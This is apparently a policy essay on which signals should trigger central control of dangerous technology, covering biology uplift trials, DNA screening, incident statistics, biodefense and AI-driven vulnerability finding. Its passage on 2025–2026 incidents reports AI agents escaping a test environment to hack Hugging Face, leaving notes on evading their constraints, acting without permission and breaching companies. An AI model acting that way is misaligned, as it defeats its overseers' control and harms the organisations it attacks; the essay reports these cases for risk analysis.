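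These measurements are all general or cyber, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* covers biology. OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, but it still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the current lag.

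The lag measures roughly how much time a government has between a dangerous result in a closed model and the same capability becoming available without safeguards, which is close to what Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Four months is enough to take a last step that has already been prepared, but not to build a licensing system that takes two years. A short lag adds nobody to *N* if the closed model gives novices no real help in a laboratory.

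The falling cost of a given capability is another proxy. AISI compared what pairs of models cost on tasks that both solved every time. The closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Opus was about 45 times as expensive, but the comparison uses advertised prices, and DeepSeek did worse on long simulated attacks. In biology a drop like this probably matters little, because someone who can pay for a laboratory can already afford the more expensive model. The cost of the whole project, including equipment and skilled work, is a better proxy there.

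### Screening and access to materials

DNA synthesis screening can reduce *N* by restricting access to materials rather than knowledge. The summary of *Delay, Detect, Defend* claims that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction in *N* would undo six to seven doublings, or about five and a half years of growth if *N* doubles every ten months.

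That is a forecast by an advocate of screening, and "universal" is a demanding condition because buyers can look for the least careful company. The best evidence would come from authorized testers who place disguised orders and record how many companies refuse them. The worst company's record would be more informative than the average. Experts in Righetti's survey disagreed widely about how hard it is to acquire the DNA. The median expert gave a science graduate about a 10 per cent chance of acquiring it even without mandatory screening, and a large cluster gave a far higher chance. These tests could narrow that disagreement fairly cheaply.

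### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Uplift trials come closest to measuring *N*, because they test whether people can do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest so far in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

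The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not significant. AI users did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though this could be chance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

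A 1.4-fold rise in *N* is half a doubling. If *N* doubles every ten months, that rise brings forward the date when *N* reaches the critical value by only five months. Even a rise at the top of the range brings the date forward by about 14 months.

The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AI users' belief that the models helped them declined from the second week to the eighth. If cloning was the hardest step, these results fit Montague's point about single obstacles.

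So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, but with the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A very large effect does look unlikely in this setting, however. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had set his threshold for concern at a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates over three months. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about ten points worse to seven points better.

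The result applies to mid-2025 models and to novices with four hours of AI training. Later models are more capable, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in the kind of sequence work that went wrong. They say their figures should not be used as a worst-case estimate. The trial may also overstate what novices could do on their own, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into simplified pieces. The 6.6 per cent completion rate without AI therefore can't replace Righetti's guess that about 1 per cent of science graduates could make a virus.

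AI developers also run their own tests and set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats. That summer's trial, which included OpenAI's models, found no significant rise in completed workflows. The warning may still have been right, because benchmarks and expert red teams can detect a dangerous capability before novices know how to use it. But developers have reason to be cautious before they are certain, so a threshold crossing alone does not show how far *N* has risen, though it is a good reason to fund a new trial.

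In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. *N* would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newcomers are less inclined to attack than specialists. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range for the higher risk is 0.15 to 13 per cent, so its low end matches today's central estimate. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar but slightly lower medians, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

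### Which changes would count

| Proxy | Counts toward central control | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | About ten percentage points more novices finish with a freely available model, and a second trial confirms it | Large trials with current models and practiced users find little gain |
| Open-weight lag | It falls below the time that prepared controls need to start, after a closed model has done well in a trial | It grows well beyond that time |
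| Cost of a given capability | The cost of the whole project falls within ordinary people's means | Skilled work and equipment stay expensive while AI gets cheaper |
| Synthesis screening | Test orders increasingly succeed, even after companies have tightened their checks | Nearly every company refuses them |
| Published discoveries | Somebody makes public a virus that could cause a pandemic | Journals and funders keep such findings out of print |

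A rise in these proxies supports control over one domain long before it supports general surveillance. If universal screening cut access a hundredfold for everyone, *N* would fall from Righetti's 981,000 to about 9,800, well below his estimate for today, without any surveillance of the public.

The cut would not reach everyone, though, because working biologists have legitimate reasons to order DNA. In Righetti's scenario, about 40,000 biologists with PhDs could carry out an attack, and he thinks they are the group most likely to try. On his figures, they alone would produce a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.24 per cent, more than his estimate for all actors today. Screening of outsiders would have to be combined with vetting inside laboratories, because otherwise even the strictest chokepoint would miss the people best able to get past it.

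## What incident rates can and cannot show

Attacks seem easier to count than the people who could carry one out. If new technology helped attackers more than defenders, attacks should become more frequent or more damaging, and a government could use the yearly total as its trigger. People more often use incident data to argue that technology has not helped attackers more, because it has changed enormously over the centuries without a matching rise in harm.

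### The argument that the balance rarely changes

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok makes this case in his 2023 essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overrun the internet and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

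Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers need secure computers of their own. So a technology that makes attack easier may leave the balance of power between rivals largely unchanged. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to break the pattern has the burden of proof.

This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions. Someone in the 1970s told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced might have expected disaster. But the explanation works only for attackers who have something to protect. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to the essay, gives the example of an AI system that poisons the atmosphere, which it does not need to breathe. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would be a human example.

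### How harm can stay flat while the balance shifts

War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense. When defense is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held 100,000 years ago. The reply adds that a temporary advantage is enough to destroy a society, and that the victims gain nothing if the balance later recovers.

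Incident rates may also be low because attackers hold back. A commenter under the reply points out that people already have weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilization, and that the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use them. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore better evidence of motives and deterrence than of how well anyone could stop a missile.

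Incident rates can also miss a shift toward offense when defenders spend more to prevent attacks. In a follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, Tabarrok notes that accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing the carriers. He therefore expects a shift toward offense to lead mostly to more investment in defense, with few extra deaths.

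Tabarrok finds this reassuring, but it also means that a flat incident rate cannot show that the balance has stayed the same. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defense has a large advantage, a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace, and the states do worst when offense has a moderate advantage. Two equally peaceful decades can therefore differ greatly in how much the states spent on arms. Low losses also partly reflect caution, since companies would keep far less of value online if they could not mostly protect it.

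Commenters under the follow-up doubt that defenders can always adjust. One objects that the essay assumes affordable countermeasures exist, which is the point in dispute. Another argues that the two sides stay in balance only while the technology changes more slowly than they adapt. The Secret Service had decades to adapt to better rifles, but hospitals might have weeks to adapt to a new virus.

According to the reply, the war data also show that conflicts killing more than 100 people per 100,000 were unknown before 1600 but have happened several times a century since. A commenter thinks this is because wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's people but barely affected the global figure. Whatever the cause, local disasters have become global ones, and a mass-casualty trigger is meant for such disasters.

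### What a quiet period proves

A long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems. If catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*r* × *t*)

If no catastrophe occurs in *t* years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*t*. At that rate, the chance of a quiet period this long would be 5 per cent. After 20 quiet years, the yearly rate could therefore still be as high as 0.15, or about one catastrophe every seven years. It would take 300 quiet years to bring the upper bound down to 0.01.

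A rise in the rate is just as hard to detect. Suppose the true rate quadruples from 0.05 to 0.2 events a year. Five years would still pass without an event 37 per cent of the time, and even at the old rate, at least one event would occur in five years 22 per cent of the time. If officials initially see a 20 per cent chance that the rate has risen, five years without an event should lower that to about 11 per cent, while at least one event should raise it to only about 42 per cent.

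Officials can demand more events or watch for longer, but they pay for it in missed alarms or delay.

| Trigger | Chance that it fires if the rate has risen to 0.2 | Chance of a false alarm at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe in 5 years | 63% | 22% |
| At least two in 5 years | 26% | 3% |
| At least two in 10 years | 59% | 9% |
| At least three in 20 years | 76% | 8% |

The last rule is the most accurate overall, but few people would accept a policy of waiting for three catastrophes.

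Even two centuries of war data leave it unclear whether the risk of large wars has fallen. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Up to 1939, a large war, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every six years. From 1940 to 2003 only five began, or about one every 13 years. In Clauset's simulations, where the underlying risk never changes, a 64-year period has five or fewer large wars 62 per cent of the time, so the "long peace" that many scholars see as a real change could be chance. It would have to last about another 100 years before he could distinguish it from chance. In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

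Clauset can rule out a dramatic change in the frequency of large wars since 1945, but not a moderate one. If the data cannot confirm that large wars have become half as common, they probably could not reveal a similar shift toward offense either, so Tabarrok's flat line is consistent with sizable changes in the balance between offense and defense.

### Rare events that dominate the total

Incident rates also give an attack that kills ten people the same weight as one that kills 3,000. The size of terrorist attacks has a *heavy tail*, which means that attacks far larger than usual are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. Human height has no such tail. Clauset calculates that if it followed the same kind of pattern as war deaths, most Americans would be shorter than a ruler and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

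Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a freak event. The attack on New York killed about 2,750 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest in their database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed it, fitted several curves to the remaining attacks that killed at least ten people, and used the curves to estimate the chance of at least one attack that large over the 40 years. The estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent. It would therefore have been a mistake in 2000 to conclude that such an attack was almost impossible because none had happened.

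The range is wide because the choice of curve strongly affects estimates for the rarest events, and the data could not show which curve was right. One version alone had a 90 per cent range of 18 to 67 per cent.

The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on how common terrorism would be. The chance of another attack as large as September 11 was 4 to 12 per cent with about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. This is the best argument for tracking small incidents. If the same processes produce small and large attacks, analysts can use the small ones to estimate the risk of a large one long before one happens.

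That condition may not hold for a new kind of weapon. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, questions the use of past history alone to predict rare events. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that the discussion also raised doubts about whether attacks are independent and follow one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard accept that technology and geopolitics probably change the pattern in the long run. Chemical and biological attacks were rare at every size in their data, so the curves mostly describe bombs, fires and guns. Unlike a bomb, a contagious virus keeps killing as it spreads, so data on a thousand bombings would be of little use in estimating how many people an outbreak would kill.

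Raw counts can mislead even for ordinary terrorism. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8 per cent. A trigger based on the total would have fired because of the wars, even though the ability of small groups to kill on a large scale had not changed.

Comparing how often attacks of different sizes occur would be better. On Clauset and Woodard's power-law curve, attacks that kill at least ten people are about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 100. If that ratio fell to ten, the tail would be getting heavier, and planners could notice this before an attack killed thousands.

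### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Incident records cannot include disasters that leave nobody alive to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of such disasters.

Their example assumes a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period and a 10% chance that humanity survives each eruption. Humanity rarely survives many eruptions, so survivors will typically find eruptions in only one of every 11 past periods. The true chance is 5.5 times the frequency they observe.

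Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this ignores the evidence from humanity's survival. If eruptions were that common, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago, so its long survival is strong evidence that they are rare. This cancels the bias, which makes the observed frequency a fair estimate. Thomas compares this to a man who counts how often a coin lands heads, while his dog sometimes barks at heads. Once he has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin.

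Thomas seems to have the better argument, although it depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own existence. The dispute matters little for setting triggers. An attack that killed 100,000 people would leave billions to record it, so this bias would not arise. For an attack that killed everyone, a trigger based on past attacks would be useless whichever side is right. The historical record has a more serious problem: people have been able to destroy civilization for only a few generations, so most of the years since 1400 provide no evidence of whether they would.

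Another of Thomas's examples does fit incident data. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so she learns almost nothing about the small ones. Incident databases are similarly selective, because they contain only what somebody noticed and decided to publish.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best data on AI incidents cover cyberattacks. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists reported attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It has five for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

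The website warns that it counts published reports, which is not the same as counting what happened. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses of AI by attackers × successful attacks per use × share of attacks that somebody publishes

If the number of attackers using AI doubled and the share of attacks published rose from 20 to 25 per cent, there would be two and a half times as many reports, even if no attacker had become more effective. More attackers and more effective attackers can cause the same total harm, but they call for different responses. Restricting access limits the number of attackers, while better defenses limit how effective they are. A rise that comes only from more reporting needs no response.

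Changes in reporting affect proportions less than totals. AI did much or all of the attack work in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16 per cent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45 per cent). General growth in reporting would not cause this rise, because it would also add cases in which AI did little or none of the work. However, security firms and journalists may be especially keen to report attacks that AI carried out, and only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers.

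Many incidents never become public. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by SailPoint in which 39 per cent of respondents said AI agents had accessed unauthorized systems. SailPoint sells software to prevent this, so it has a reason to find a high figure. Even if the true share were a tenth of that, there would probably be far more incidents than anyone has published.

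Individual cases give more detail than the totals. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, and that the group had succeeded in a few cases. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an intrusion that lasted from July 11 to 13. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI took about another week to realize that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any.

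The Hugging Face case supports pluralistic security in one respect, because the attack was over before the developer knew about it. It also weakens any plan for central control that relies on developers to know what their systems are doing. There had been possible warnings. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints, and earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems. It is unclear whether these were connected to the break-in, and a database of completed attacks would not include them.

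In March 2026, a Meta employee's AI agent answered a colleague's technical question without permission, and someone who followed its advice exposed company data to unauthorized engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data. Because no attacker was involved, the incident is some evidence of how carefully companies use AI but very little evidence about the offense-defense balance. A count that included both this incident and the espionage campaign would combine careless mistakes with attacks.

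Reports from the last months of 2026 suggest that attacks by AI agents have continued, though the evidence varies in quality. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents reaching the company's systems through third-party software. This case should count as an attack only if it was not an authorized test. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent trying to obtain its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies.

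The most alarming account has the weakest evidence. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that a group of AI agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this and that the company remains unnamed. Careful database maintainers would record it as unconfirmed and leave it out of any trigger. If other cases confirm the pattern, though, the gap between attack and detection would matter more than one more incident in the total, because people could no longer respond before the damage was complete.

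None of these incidents came close to causing mass casualties. They show that AI systems can do more of an attacker's work, but not that anyone can use that help to kill thousands of people.

### Near misses as more frequent evidence

Planners who want earlier evidence that the catastrophe rate has risen can count serious attempts, including those that fail. Suppose one serious attempt in ten causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe rate of 0.05 a year then corresponds to one attempt every two years, and a rate of 0.2 to two attempts a year. A trigger of six attempts in five years would fire 93 per cent of the time if the rate had risen and 4 per cent of the time if it had not, compared with 63 and 22 per cent for the trigger based on a single catastrophe.

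The number of near misses tracks the risk of catastrophe only if the success rate of attempts stays the same. Suppose a new tool raises the chance of success from one in ten to four in ten, while the number of attempts stays at one every two years. Catastrophes become four times as likely, but failed attempts fall by a third. Anyone who watched only the near misses would conclude that the world was getting safer. Investigators therefore need to record how far each attempt got and why it failed. An attempt that failed because the attacker could not grow cells provides much less evidence about the defenses than one that failed because a synthesis company refused an order.

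Better policing can also uncover more plots without any rise in the number of plotters. A legal duty to report incidents, with one fixed definition of an incident, would help, although the count would jump in the first years because of the new reporting, even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same. For cyberattacks, researchers can avoid the reporting problem by running decoy systems with no legitimate users, which record every attack on them, whether or not a journalist would have written about it.

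| Incident measure | Reading that would count | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful break-ins per decoy system | A rise over several quarters, with up-to-date defenses | Attackers have shifted to the kind of system that the decoys imitate |
| Share of attacks in which AI does most of the work | A steady rise under fixed reporting rules | Companies prefer to publish these cases |
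| Time to complete an attack, compared with time to notice it | Attackers regularly finish first | Investigators have started to find older intrusions |
| Serious attempts at mass harm | More attempts, or attempts that get further before they fail | Police are looking harder |
| Large attacks as a share of all deadly attacks | A rise in several regions | A war in one region |
| Defensive spending while incidents stay flat | Spending grows much faster than the value of what it protects | Companies overspend after a scare |

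The last measure tracks the shift that Tabarrok expects to see in budgets rather than deaths. Most of the others could justify a small, reversible step, such as tighter vetting, before they could justify a new authority. A rise in cyber incidents should change only the rules for computing, since it is weak evidence about pathogens.

### Why a catastrophe is a poor trigger

The Course Correct points out that people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This is hardly possible with potentially catastrophic technologies, because the first serious failure may cost millions of lives. Governments run that risk if they leave the decision until a mass-casualty attack happens.

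Waiting for the signal also leaves people exposed after it arrives. If the yearly rate has risen to 0.2 and a new licensing system takes two years to set up, there is a 33 per cent chance of another catastrophe before the system is in place. Heavy tails make this worse, because the first large attack may be at least as large as the second.

Even a catastrophe does not necessarily mean that the risk has risen. At the old rate of 0.05 a year, one would happen about every 20 years even if nothing had changed, so a society that centralized in response could be giving up freedoms because of bad luck. To judge whether the risk had risen, investigators would have to find out whether the attacker used a new and cheap method that others could copy. They could investigate the same question after a failed attempt, years earlier and before anyone had died.

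## Progress in defenses that work against many threats

Planners can measure whether defenses are improving without waiting for an attempted attack, for example by counting the schools with air filters or the hospitals that run up-to-date software. The most useful defenses to count are *broad-spectrum* ones, which work against a whole class of threats, including threats nobody has identified yet. A filter that catches small airborne particles works against measles and also against an airborne virus that somebody designs next year, whereas a measles vaccine protects only against measles.

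### Four stages of progress

A promising trial can come years before anyone is safer, so it helps to track four stages separately:

1. The defense works in trials.
2. Companies produce it in quantity.
3. It covers most of the people or systems that need it.
4. It holds against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

Only two kinds of progress support pluralistic security: defenses covering more people, and defenses continuing to work as threats adapt. A successful trial or a full warehouse shows that wide protection is possible, but hardly anyone has that protection yet. Coverage can also shrink as filters clog, masks expire and old software stops receiving updates, so someone has to keep measuring it.

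Partial coverage may not stop an epidemic. In the simplest epidemic model, each case infects *R* other people when there is no defense. Suppose a defense covers a share *c* of the occasions on which people would infect each other, and prevents a share *e* of those infections. Each case then infects *R* × (1 − *c* × *e*) people, and the outbreak shrinks only if this is below 1. The coverage must therefore be higher than

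(1 − 1/*R*)/*e*

| People each case infects without a defense | Coverage needed if the defense prevents 80% of infections | Coverage needed if it prevents 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 35% |
| 2 | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 83% | 70% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% |
| 6 | Impossible | 88% |

If an attacker can choose a more contagious virus, coverage that would stop one virus may not stop the next. Two defenses that fall short separately can still succeed together. If each case would otherwise infect three people, filters that cover 60 per cent of transmission and prevent 80 per cent of infections there reduce that number to about 1.6. Masks that are just as effective but cover 50 per cent reduce it to 1.8. If filters and masks overlap only by chance, using both reduces it to 0.94, and the epidemic dies out.

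### Biological defenses

An ordinary test looks for one known pathogen. *Pathogen-agnostic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or swabs from travelers, and software then looks for anything unfamiliar or growing quickly, so nobody has to choose a target in advance. But sequencing can only detect an outbreak, not stop it, and it detects it late. Suppose a network detects a virus once one in 1,000 residents of a city of 10 million, or 10,000 people, have caught it. If infections double every four days, a week's delay in the laboratory raises the total to about 34,000. Sequencing also misses outbreaks in places that nobody samples.

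Cleaner air can help before anyone detects an outbreak. Ventilation dilutes what people breathe out, and filters remove particles from the air. *Far-UVC* lamps use a shorter ultraviolet wavelength than ordinary germicidal lamps. The light damages microbes in the air but hardly penetrates skin, so the lamps are meant to run while people are in the room. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus people breathe in is inversely proportional to how quickly it disappears from the air, so going from the equivalent of two air changes an hour to twelve cuts the dose to a sixth. Cleaner air gives less protection to two people talking face to face, and none against a pathogen that spreads through food, touch or insects. Coverage grows slowly because somebody has to equip and maintain each building.

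Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter the air, can protect people in buildings without protective equipment of their own. They don't help anyone infected before the alarm, and few people can wear one all day. If a country keeps a respirator for every resident in three central warehouses, it has produced enough but still has to get them to people. Planners would learn more from a drill that measures how many households receive one within a week than from the size of the stockpile.

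Broad vaccines and antivirals target features that many viruses share. A universal flu vaccine, for example, would target parts of the flu virus that barely change from strain to strain. It would not protect against a coronavirus, however, and antivirals don't work against bacteria. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends investing in broad vaccines and antivirals, and in factories that can scale up quickly, though she says she is not a biosecurity expert.

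The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The first Covid vaccines took most of a year, so this would be a large improvement, but 100 days is still a long time in an epidemic. Infections that double every ten days grow about a thousandfold in that time, and those that double every five days grow about a millionfold, unless the virus runs out of people to infect first. Factories then have to make the doses, and nurses have to give them. Even if the mission succeeds completely, we could still depend on masks and clean air to slow the virus until people are vaccinated.

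None of these measures yet protects most people against an unfamiliar airborne pathogen. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists early detection networks and stockpiles of vaccines and equipment among the ways to build resilience against AI-enabled biological attacks, but it finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures are effective against AI-related risks. Until trials and drills provide such evidence, biological defense is a reason for hope about the future balance, but planners should give it very little weight in decisions about the current one.

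### Software: finding flaws is now the easy part

The data on software defenses are better. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. After about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older model.

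Fixes have not kept up in *open-source* software, code that anyone can read and reuse and that volunteers often maintain. The counts come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard as of November 2, 2026.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
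| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the rows do not form a single sequence. Maintainers have patched about 12 per cent of what they received. At 100 patches a month, they would need almost four years to clear the rest, even if nobody reported another flaw.

Outsiders doubt parts of this account. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, total findings rose by 11,813 and those fixes by 15. Only two of the 442 published flaws that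 VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic have been seen in real attacks.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they checked. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 unchecked reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed nine. One project can't settle the overall rate, but it does show how much work unchecked reports can create for maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. This weakens VulnCheck's reading of a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people found the flaws first.

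Despite these disagreements, VulnCheck and Anthropic both report far more flaws found than fixed. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Companies that fix their own code have moved faster, using an Anthropic product to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main bottleneck therefore seems to be people's time, and funding can buy more of it.

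Anthropic's dashboard also doesn't track whether users install the patches. Sometimes users have no patch to install because of a "backport gap", where developers fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version they have released (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). These gaps have become easy to find, presumably for attackers as well. Red Hat, a software company, and its owner IBM are trying to close them through a project called Lightwell, which adapts fixes to the older versions that customers still use. They have fixed over 400 flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The early adopters that the article names are large financial firms, not the organizations with the weakest defenses.

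### Preventing whole classes of flaws

*Memory-safe* programming languages prevent a whole class of flaws that would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. In older languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers often use such mistakes to take control. A language such as Rust blocks most of them automatically. Vander Stoep (2025), of Google's Android team, reports that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws for its size as its C and C++ code. In 2025, memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

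That second figure is a share of flaws, so it does not measure how many phones are safe, and it would also fall if other kinds of flaws became more common. Attackers can switch to those other kinds. Anthropic's public list includes a complete bypass of the login checks in the messaging program Rocket.Chat, a kind of flaw that memory safety does not prevent. Old code is another obstacle, but the US research agency DARPA is funding tools that translate C into Rust, which could make old code much cheaper to replace.

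*Formal verification* goes further. Programmers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. This has been extremely laborious. According to *PROMISE* (2026), the verified core of one operating system, CertiKOS, has fewer than 7,000 lines of code but nearly 200,000 lines of proof.

AI suits this work unusually well because a conventional program can check each proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that a wrong proof therefore wastes time but does no other harm. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a system that verified 128 of the 129 functions in a set of small Rust modules. In another study, the best combination of AI models and tools solved over 80 per cent of 849 proof tasks from real verified projects. However, as of April, *PROMISE* judged that AI-assisted proof was still far from scaling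 to large projects.

A proof also covers only the requirements the programmers wrote down. If they forgot to require that the program check passwords, it could pass verification and let everyone in. An attacker who adapts will look for such omissions or trick an employee instead. Tests of verified software should let attackers try any route into the organization, because testing the code alone would make the defense look better than it is.

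### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can sometimes see a threat coming, because the most capable AI models usually gain a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to have. Toner wants governments to use the time in between, the *adaptation buffer*, to protect people rather than try to keep the ability from attackers forever. To show why permanent restriction would fail, she imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

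The buffer helps only if defenders finish in time. If they start when the ability first appears,

exposed time = deployment time − adaptation buffer

when the result is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a defense takes nine months to deploy and the buffer is four months, about as long as open-weight models have recently lagged behind the frontier. People are then exposed for five months. Starting five months earlier, on the strength of a forecast, would remove the exposure, and so would cutting the deployment time to four months. A government could also delay the release of open-weight models with the ability, which lengthens the buffer. Toner supports delays of this limited kind. She also wants better forecasts, and says that companies' uplift trials are a good start.

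Deployment time here should be counted until most people or systems have the defense, as Project Glasswing shows. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but most reported flaws have no patch yet, and finished patches still have to reach users. If open-weight models lag Mythos Preview by four to seven months, as they recently have on cyber tasks, the buffer that began with the project in April ended between August and November, with most of the reported flaws still open. This comparison is rough because many of the reports were recent and benchmarks may understate the lag.

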